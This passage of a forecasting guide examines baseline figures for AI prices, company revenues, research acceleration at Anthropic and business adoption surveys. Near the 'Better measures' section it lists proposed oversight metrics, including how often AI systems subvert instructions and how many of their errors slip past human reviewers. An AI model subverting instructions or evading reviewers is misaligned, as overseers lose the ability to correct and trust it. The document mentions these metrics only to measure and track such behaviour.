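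Dividing by the success rate assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is often false. GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks, and more retries would probably not have helped.

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall range from 5-fold to 900-fold a year. In March 2025 Epoch AI compared token prices at fixed scores on several tests and found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest declines had begun only after January 2024, so those estimates covered a short period. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the cost of running a whole test, and found that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Newer models often reach a given score by writing much longer answers, which makes the test more expensive to run but doesn't affect the token price. The two studies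 also used different models and dates, so longer answers may not explain the whole gap.

Using the wrong time span can distort even a simple calculation. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. It described this as a 280-fold drop in about 18 months, but those dates are 23 months apart. The price therefore fell about 19-fold a year, rather than the 43-fold a year that 18 months would imply.

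The task price is the better starting point for forecasting what customers will spend, or whether a firm will replace paid work with AI. That price may not keep falling at the old rate. Todd reports that the rent for an H100 chip had been dropping by around 30 percent a year, but rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote, to about $2 an hour. Customers could probably afford more, because he estimates that a one-hour coding task would cost $30 to give to a person, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could do it for $0.30.

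### Run rates and accounts

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for services it delivered during a period. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period, usually a month, up to a year. Annual recurring revenue should include only yearly income that the company expects to repeat, such as subscriptions. AI companies sell much of their output by the token to customers who can stop at any time, and no accounting rule determines whether this revenue counts as recurring.

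For a company that grows slowly, these measures are close together. If revenue grows by a steady factor of g a year, the run rate at the end of the year exceeds the revenue booked during that year by a factor of

ln g / (1 − 1/g)

If revenue grows fourfold over a year at a steady rate, the annualized run rate at the end of the year is 1.8 times the revenue earned during that year. At twelvefold growth, it is 2.7 times, so a forecaster who mistakes the run rate for the year's revenue starts from a figure almost three times too high.

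In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's run rates were consistent with its accounts to within 8 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in the first seven months of that year. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, Anthropic should have booked about $1.08 billion in the first half. It booked $1.163 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which cites the company's filing for a stock market listing. But the same growth would put the run rate at about $4 billion by the end of June, more than three times what Anthropic had booked so far that year.

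Cloud companies also resell AI models, and developers can count those sales gross or net. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company passes on $70, the developer records $100 of revenue and $30 of costs under gross counting, or $70 of revenue under net counting, with the same profit either way. Under accounting rules, the method depends on whether the developer controls the service before the customer gets it, which varies by contract.

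The difference can be much larger than in that example. On a net basis, every $100 that Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models added $20 to OpenAI's revenue until April 2026, and has added nothing since. A growth rate calculated across that date therefore understates the growth in customers' use of OpenAI's models. Ranking OpenAI and Anthropic by revenue also means little until both figures are on the same basis.

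### Leaks and filings

Most revenue figures for private companies come from unnamed sources. Anthropic's can now be checked because its prospectus leaked in September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*) and the company filed the public version on October 26. The filing confirmed figures that Reuters had published earlier, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026). This is only one case of leaked figures proving accurate, and somebody had copied them from a formal document. A source who remembers a number from a meeting may be less reliable.

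Summaries of filings can also mislead. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions a net loss of $80.7 billion. Both figures cover six months, so a reader who took the first for annual revenue would start from half the right level. Little of the loss came from running the business. Financial Express explains that $72.4 billion of it is a non-cash charge, recorded because a rise in Anthropic's valuation made its convertible notes and similar instruments worth more. The operating loss was $693 million, and on the company's own adjusted measure it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

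Auditors check the annual figures in such a filing, but normally not the half-year figures. Anthropic's most reliable figure is therefore the $4.585 billion it booked in 2025, though the less certain $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 is the most useful to a forecaster.

### One company, seven growth rates

All of the following describe Anthropic. The half-year rates come from subtracting and dividing the booked figures, and the last row comes from Todd.

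| Period | Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | Full-year revenue | 9.4× |
| 2024 to 2025 | Full-year revenue | 11.9× |
| First half to second half of 2025 | Half-year revenue, annualized | 8.7× |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Half-year revenue | 14.0× |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | Quarterly revenue | 14.7× |
| Second half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | Half-year revenue, annualized | 22.6× |
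| January to March 2026 | Run rate, annualized | 81× |

None of these figures is a mistake. A rate of 81-fold a year means that revenue tripled in three months, as it apparently did. Annualizing assumes that revenue would keep tripling every quarter, which Todd thought unlikely because there wasn't enough computing power to serve the customers. Comparisons with the same period a year earlier average over twelve months, so they are slow to show a change. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that growth did slow in the third quarter, and he expects it to have picked up again in the fourth.

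A forecaster could cite the filing to justify multiplying Anthropic's revenue by either 9 or 23 to project it a year ahead. A factor near 14 is more defensible for the year to June, but it is probably too high for the current growth rate if the third quarter's slowdown has lasted.

OpenAI's revenue series is patchier because there is no public filing to check it against. Epoch AI puts the company's annualized revenue at $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion that August, and OpenAI's finance chief said it had passed $20 billion by the end of the year. On August 13, 2026, The Business Times reported that it was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Less than seven weeks later, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that it was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

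The last two reports probably don't measure the same thing, since together they would mean that revenue grew by 75 percent in 47 days, a rate of more than 70-fold a year. The first gives a run rate and the second recurring revenue, "tops $40 billion" is only a lower limit, and either figure may describe an earlier month than the one in which it appeared. Growth from the $13 billion of August 2025 would be threefold in a year by the lower figure and more than fivefold in about 13 months by the higher one. Until OpenAI publishes accounts, a sensible baseline for the autumn of 2026 is from $40 billion to $70 billion a year, with no confidence about where in that range the true figure lies.

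Combined revenue can also be misleading, because its growth rate can rise even when each company's stays the same. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in early 2026. Suppose that OpenAI starts at $5 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts at $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep its own growth rate once it had no more customers to take from OpenAI, or fall back to OpenAI's.

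### How much AI contributes to AI research

Companies have no standard way to report this, so they publish several measures that look as though they should agree.

| Measure | Latest value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026; 50% at Google, early 2026 | Code, whatever it is worth |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Lines per day |
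| Research that Claude "leads" | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Research work, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Staff estimates | 12 times as productive, autumn 2026 | Employees' sense of their work with and without AI |
| Pace of capability gains | 1.9 times the earlier pace, since October 2025 | Benchmark scores, whatever the cause |

If AI writes 80 percent of a company's code, the company may be producing five times as much code as before, or the same amount with less typing, so output has to be measured separately. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality.

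These two numbers also constrain each other. If output is eight times the old level and people write a fifth of it, they write 1.6 times as much code by hand as they used to, on top of supervising the AI. For people to write no more than before, the AI's share would have to be at least 87.5 percent. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of "over 80 percent", but the true share is probably well above 80 percent, unless the two figures cover different groups of people.

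Writing code is also only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, the same mix of work would take 1/2 + 1/16 of the old time, a speed-up of 1.8. With infinitely fast coding, the speed-up would be 2. Researchers can also change the mix and take on work that wasn't worth doing before. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that Anthropic studied its staff in August 2025 and found that such tasks made up 27 percent of the work they did with Claude. Those tasks are presumably worth less than the rest.

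Anthropic's index of the research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The index is a more direct measure of research automation than a count of lines of code, but humans still supervise the projects Claude leads, and the index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how much that work contributes. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so a change in the rating model could be mistaken for a change in the research. Thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Even if the trend continues, a high score on this index wouldn't show how fast models are improving.

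### Surveys of speed-up

In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers said that Claude Opus 4.6 multiplied their productivity by a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. In the spring, the geometric mean for Mythos Preview was 4. Todd, who reports these figures, describes the change as growth of about 16-fold a year, which is right if the multiplier rose from 2 to 4 in three months. Starting from the mean of 2.5 gives less than 7-fold a year. Neither comparison is sound, because the first compares a median with a geometric mean and the second compares an ordinary mean with a geometric mean.

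By the autumn, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the estimate staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

There are good reasons to think the reported levels are too high. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and people who like using AI are more likely to answer a poll about it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated the true gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times, while the staff put it at 4 times.

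More productive researchers also don't produce proportionally faster progress, because research needs computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't add any chips. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labor productivity would speed up overall progress 1.2-fold. If the relationship is a power law,

overall pace = (labor productivity)^a

then his two numbers give a ≈ 0.39, and the staff estimates convert as follows:

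| Labor productivity | Source of the estimate | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview | 1.2× |
| 4× | Staff, for Mythos Preview | 1.7× |
| 6× | Staff, for Mythos 5 | 2.0× |
| 12× | Staff, for the best internal model | 2.6× |

An exponent fitted to one pair of numbers is a rule of thumb at best, but it agrees with Anthropic's view that a fourfold gain for its researchers would speed up progress less than twofold. If staff still overstate their productivity by a factor of 2.5, as Greenblatt's estimate implied for Mythos Preview, the claimed twelvefold gain falls to 4.8-fold, and the exponent gives an overall pace of 1.8 times. People could therefore report, in good faith, both a twelvefold productivity gain and a less than twofold acceleration at the same laboratory.

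### The twofold test

Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress and whether the doubling has lasted, which none of the surveys measures directly. To determine this, the company needs a measure of capability, an earlier rate to compare with, and an estimate of how fast progress would be without AI's help. A single impressive model isn't enough evidence of a lasting change. By Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but Todd thought that an unusually large training run, or catching up with competitors, could explain the jump.

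METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence on research automation more than once. In May 2026, it reviewed the argument in the company's February Risk Report that Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument rested partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". And the report covered full automation of research but not the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before then.

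A similar survey that Todd describes illustrates the objection to the sample size. One of 18 researchers asked about Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all staff who would agree would run from almost zero to 27 percent.

METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public sign of automated research also supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

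In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. A forecaster who had read only the public statement might have started from 1.3 or 1.5.

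METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report and now works at METR, went further, saying that from her reading Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

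### The assessment of November 5

METR published that review with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the assessment, METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measurement is the slope of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As thezvi quotes it, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider judgment that the pace has roughly doubled also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no bottleneck that would stop further gains within 12 months, though it said it might be missing one.

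That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. An acceleration is a ratio, so it comes out high if the earlier rate was unusually low. METR lists this as one reason it might have overestimated, according to the summary translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If Anthropic fell behind during 2024 and most of 2025 and then caught up, part of its doubling is a recovery, and a forecaster of the whole field should use something closer to 1.4.

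The index also consists of well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" work. But METR also thinks its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the added speed, AI alone would have raised a pace that doubled to only 1.8 times its original level. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its pace without AI alone accounting for the doubling, and whether the company has passed a test of AI's effect depends on a margin far smaller than the error in any of these numbers. METR also believes that other causes played a large part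 in late 2025, so the share due to AI may have been growing.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. According to Chan and Huamani, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its conclusion is more credible than the company's own claim, but for now outsiders have to take it on trust.

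Anthropic broadly accepts the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement in full. He defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The first reason suits a company that was about to sell shares, but the second is hard to dismiss for anyone who shares METR's worries about acceleration. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy.

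For a forecast starting in late 2026, it is reasonable to assume that Anthropic is progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast). This baseline covers only Anthropic and includes models it hasn't released.

### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They don't expect any one of them to settle the matter, and argue that the weaknesses of one can be offset by another. These are the ones that bear most directly on how much of the research AI is doing:

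| Proposed metric | What a forecaster could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | What AI could automate, before anyone relies on it |
| Randomized comparisons of people with and without AI | The actual speed-up on the tasks tested |
| Staff surveys | Differences between teams, such as safety and capabilities |
| How researchers divide their time | How much of the job coding was, and is |
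| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people or adding to their work |
| How the company divides its compute | How much goes to experiments and to AI agents |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to machines |

Records of how researchers spend their time would help immediately, because the calculation that turned an eightfold increase in coding into a 1.8-fold speed-up relied on an assumption that coding took half the day. Capital's share of spending is easier to collect but harder to interpret, because it rises when a company replaces researchers with AI agents, but also when the company buys a bigger cluster or chip rents go up, as they did in early 2026.

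The other metrics concern human oversight of the research. They include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, how often they subvert instructions, and how many of their errors get past human reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest reading some of these metrics in pairs. If AI is making more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is a worse sign than either change alone.

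Companies hold nearly all of this information, and some of it is as sensitive as what Anthropic redacted. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments use confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals published. Totals would hide which company was ahead, but they would also keep one company's recovery from being mistaken for an acceleration of the field. Outsiders can start by estimating the number of researchers and the division of compute from public sources.

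## Adoption measured by surveys and usage records

Company revenue shows how much customers pay for AI, but not how many people or firms use it. Published answers to that question differ several-fold for the same country in the same months. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
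|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms | Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey (university and Fed economists) | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| The same | Executives | Workers whose firm uses any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

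Much of the spread comes from the third column, since a firm can use AI while most of its workers don't.

### The Census Bureau's question

The Census Bureau's survey is the main US source on AI adoption by firms. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the sample is about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups. The Bureau surveys a different group every two weeks, so each business's turn comes every 12 weeks.

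From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that definition, adoption rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to EIG, a US research group.

On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". The first survey with the new wording gave a rate of 17.3 percent, and the rate was about 18 percent by the end of the year. The old series had been rising by about 0.3 points a month, and the two series were only a month or two apart, so actual growth explains less than one point of the jump.

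The rest of the jump came from the wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that the old question left out finance, sales and customer service, and that a software company might not know whether it produces "goods". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among European Union firms that use AI, only 21 percent use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales.

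European statistical offices show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. The resulting rate averages five times the rate for production alone. In the US, about 7 percent of firms used AI in production in early 2025. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern and predicted that 34 percent would use it for any purpose. The rate measured by the new Census question was half that. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but this makes little difference. The economists suspect that firms recall more uses when shown a list of technologies than when asked a single general question. Many American firms may also have interpreted "goods or services" in the old question loosely, in which case it undercounted AI use by less than the European comparison implies.

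### Joining the two series

The published figures under the old wording end before those under the new wording begin, so joining the two series requires an assumption about the past. A forecaster can add 7.3 points to every old value or multiply every old value by 1.73. Both methods turn the last old value, 10 percent, into 17.3 percent, but they give very different values for earlier dates.

| Method | Adoption at the start of 2024 | Growth per year to November 2025 |
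|---|---|---|
| Ignore the change of wording | 4.6% | 105% |
| Multiply old values by 1.73 | 8.0% | 52% |
| Add 7.3 points to old values | 11.9% | 22% |

The first row is wrong, but the evidence doesn't settle which of the others is better. Allen reports that the new wording raised the rate for professional services by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, and the rate for manufacturing by 7.5 points, or 159 percent. The increases are much closer in points than in percentages, which favors adding. But European countries where more firms use AI in production also have much higher rates of AI use for any purpose, which favors multiplying.

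The safest course is to keep the series separate, as the writer Poleg does in his chart, and to calculate growth only between readings that use the same wording. If a single long series is needed, its value for the start of 2024 is best given as 8 to 12 percent. Neither adjustment is suitable for a single industry.

### The latest reading

The second wording lasted less than a year. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, found that since October 19 the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the old name was AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* gives the answers on either side of the change:

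| Answer | Last survey that said "AI" | First survey that said "Super Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

No one has established that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers, but the earlier rewording also came with a rise. Under the original question in 2025, 6.5 percent of companies weren't sure, according to ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption*, and the share was 10 or 11 percent by the end of that year.

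Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so the small overall fall in "yes" answers is not evidence that adoption fell.

The latest reading, from a table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, is 25.0 percent for the two weeks that ended on November 1, 2026. A single reading is an unreliable starting value because the next survey goes to different businesses. For example, the rate dropped from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February 2026 and was back at 18.9 a month later. Averaging the last six readings, so that each group of businesses counts once, gives 24.1 percent. That average describes a period centered about five weeks before the latest reading. Five weeks of growth at the recent pace would raise it to 25.0 percent, so the latest reading looks sound.

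Averaging doesn't remove every false signal. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of six-survey averages in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees fell from around 14 percent to 12 percent. Some readers concluded that big companies were giving up on AI. Willison shows that, under the broader question, the rate for firms of that size rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, so the dip, if it was real, didn't last.

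### Counting firms and counting workers

Even with identical answers, the rate depends on whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its staff. If firm *i* has nᵢ workers, and aᵢ is 1 when it uses AI and 0 when it doesn't, then for N firms

share of firms = Σ aᵢ / N

share of workers at firms that use AI = Σ nᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Suppose a country has 90 firms with 10 workers each, of which 15 percent use AI, and 10 firms with 1,000 workers each, of which 60 percent use it.

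| | Firms | Firms using AI | Workers | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 13.5 | 900 | 135 |
| Large | 10 | 6 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 100 | 19.5 | 10,900 | 6,135 |

The adoption rate is 19.5 percent among firms, but firms that use AI employ 56 percent of workers. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI themselves. If half the workers at AI-using firms use it and no other workers do, that share is 28 percent.

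US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of all firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and large firms are more likely to use AI. Internationally, IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports an OECD estimate that 20 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52 percent of firms with 250 or more.

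*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) calculated both rates from a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey from November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers. If the ratio between the two rates hasn't changed, the 25 percent of firms using AI in the latest reading employ about 44 percent of workers.

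Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in what the surveys count are probably the biggest reason for the gap between the Census figure of 18 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32 percent, which leaves a gap of 46 points. Part of the remaining gap arises because the Atlanta Fed also counts robotics and older kinds of machine learning. Its figure falls to 54 percent when only language models count. Allen adds that executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, and may feel pressure to report it.

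The Census figures are also hard to reconcile with what workers report. Bonney and colleagues found that workers use AI in their tasks at 23 percent of firms, which employ 41 percent of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Both findings could be true only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, or if people outside the Census survey, such as government employees, used it far more than average. More likely, the Census survey misses some use, the worker survey overstates it, or both.

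Allen recommends the Census survey for forecasting how many businesses will use AI, and the Real-Time Population Survey for forecasting how many workers will. He treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

### Any use and regular use

In the Real-Time Population Survey for November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35.2 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day. Asking about the previous week therefore gives nearly the same rate as asking with no time limit, but daily use is less than a third as common. A survey by Hartley and colleagues that December found that 33 percent of workers who use AI used it daily. The comparable figure from the Real-Time Population Survey is 29 percent, since its 12 percent is a share of all workers.

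Surveys of small businesses show the same drop from any use to regular use. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 88 percent of businesses had used AI at some time, 74 percent used it at least occasionally and 44 percent used it frequently, so the reported adoption rate could be any of the three, depending on how use is defined.

Even regular users of AI may spend very little time on it. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

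Use is also shallow when researchers count tasks instead of hours. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of job tasks for which at least half of the people who do them use AI is under 3 percent. An adoption rate of 41 percent is therefore the wrong starting point for a productivity forecast.

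### Who answers

The Census Bureau gets about 20,000 responses from each group of 200,000 businesses. It adjusts the weights for nonresponse, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* describes, but weights can only correct for differences the Bureau knows about. With 25 percent of respondents using AI, the true rate would be 16 percent if only 15 percent of nonrespondents use it, and 34 percent if 35 percent do. There's no reason to expect a bias that large, but the published figures can't exclude it.

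Many other business surveys don't use a random sample. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training program for small businesses. Only 15 percent had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a program are probably more ambitious than most, and according to the article, the findings don't represent all small firms.

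The US Chamber of Commerce puts AI use among small businesses at 66 percent, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Census rate for firms with fewer than 50 employees was 21 to 24 percent, depending on firm size, over the summer and early autumn of 2026. ITPro's *UK small businesses are charging ahead on AI adoption* reports that Intuit, which sells accounting software with AI features, puts regular use in Britain at 88 percent.

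McKinsey's 2025 survey also put adoption at about 88 percent, for businesses of all sizes. It was a paid internet survey, and it's hard to know whether the people who answer such surveys are executives or how much they know about their company's use of AI. It also counts respondents, so a company with 50,000 employees and some AI in its marketing department is recorded as a full "yes". The figure is useful for comparison with McKinsey's earlier surveys, but it isn't a sensible baseline for the share of US firms that use AI.

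### What the surveys agree on

*Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) reviewed 16 surveys for the Federal Reserve. Firm surveys gave adoption rates from 5 to about 40 percent, and worker surveys gave 20 to 40 percent. Every survey that had run more than once showed rapid growth.

The growth rates look inconsistent too, but mainly because the surveys start from different levels. Log-odds, the scale that suits quantities with a ceiling, make the series easier to compare:

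| Series | Change | Growth per year | Rise in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, first wording | 5.7% to 9.6%, year to September 2025 | 68% | 0.56 |
| Census, second wording | 17.3% to 24.6%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 49% | 0.50 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 31.0% to 40.7%, year to November 2025 | 31% | 0.42 |

A current rate of 0.4 to 0.6 a year is therefore fairly well supported, although the level of adoption depends on the definition. At this rate, a forecaster who answered a question about firms by starting from the 41 percent figure for workers at the end of 2025, instead of the 18 percent figure for firms, would expect firms to reach any given level more than two years too early.

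### Users, payments and logs

Usage records don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to answer, but they rarely count distinct people. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025 and 800 million that October. Both figures are worldwide and too old to use as current values. A person with a work account and a private one can be counted twice. If one user in ten had two accounts, 800 million accounts would belong to about 727 million people. The figures also exclude people who use only a rival chatbot or a product built on OpenAI's models.

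Someone counted as a weekly user may have typed only one question that week. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, an average of about 25 a week for each of its 700 million weekly users. Use is probably uneven, with a small group of very heavy users and a large group who send only a few prompts.

Payment records show which businesses buy AI. Ramp, which issues company cards, can see when a customer pays an AI developer. It can't see employees who use a free chatbot or pay for one themselves, or AI bundled with office software. It also can't tell whether anyone uses what the business bought, and its customers aren't a random sample of businesses.

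Job advertisements are a less direct record of AI adoption. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 1.3 percent of the smallest third of firms mentioned AI in their postings in 2025, compared with 49.9 percent of the largest 1 percent. This exaggerates the difference in adoption, because large firms post more jobs and so have more chances to mention AI. Firms that use AI also have no reason to mention it when the advertised job doesn't involve it, as when a bakery that plans its shifts with a chatbot advertises for a baker.

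AI companies' logs are the best evidence of what people use the models for. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites Anthropic's index of Claude usage, which shows the heaviest use among office workers with middle to high wages and for tasks that require more education. But each company's logs cover only its own customers. Also, if researchers count conversations, a programmer who starts 200 a week counts as much as 200 people who start one each, so the share of conversations about programming doesn't measure the share of users who program.

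Employers can measure use through workplace software. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), Microsoft counts someone as an active user of its Copilot assistant after one deliberate action in 28 days. Stricter categories include "habitual" users, who have used Copilot in at least nine of the past 12 weeks, and "power" users, who are habitual users averaging at least 15 actions a week. Depending on the category, the same behavior could count nearly everyone at a company as a user or only a small minority.

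ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, found that 57 percent of AI users spent under 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. Among the more than 120,000 workers it tracked, 82 percent of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2 percent had made it a consistent part of their work. Time in a tool is an imperfect measure of how deeply people use AI, since an AI agent can work for an hour after a one-minute instruction.

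Young proposes using usage records to place groups of workers in five stages, from first noticing a tool to depending on it, with published thresholds for each stage. He has tested the method only on simulated workers, and he says the thresholds still need to be checked against real outcomes. The method would also miss unofficial use. An employee who pastes a work email into a chatbot on her own phone would count as an AI user in a worker survey, but her employer's software would not record that use.

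## How to build a reference set and keep it current

A reference set is a maintained collection of baseline values, each with its definition, date, source and uncertainty. It can be as small as a spreadsheet with twenty rows. A forecaster who keeps one doesn't have to look up the same numbers before every forecast, and can find out later which starting values were wrong. The procedure has seven steps:

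1. Choose the quantities that move the forecast most.
2. Define each one before looking for a number.
3. Collect estimates that don't share a source.
4. Record the value with its range, as-of date, source, method and confidence.
5. When estimates conflict, compare their definitions first.
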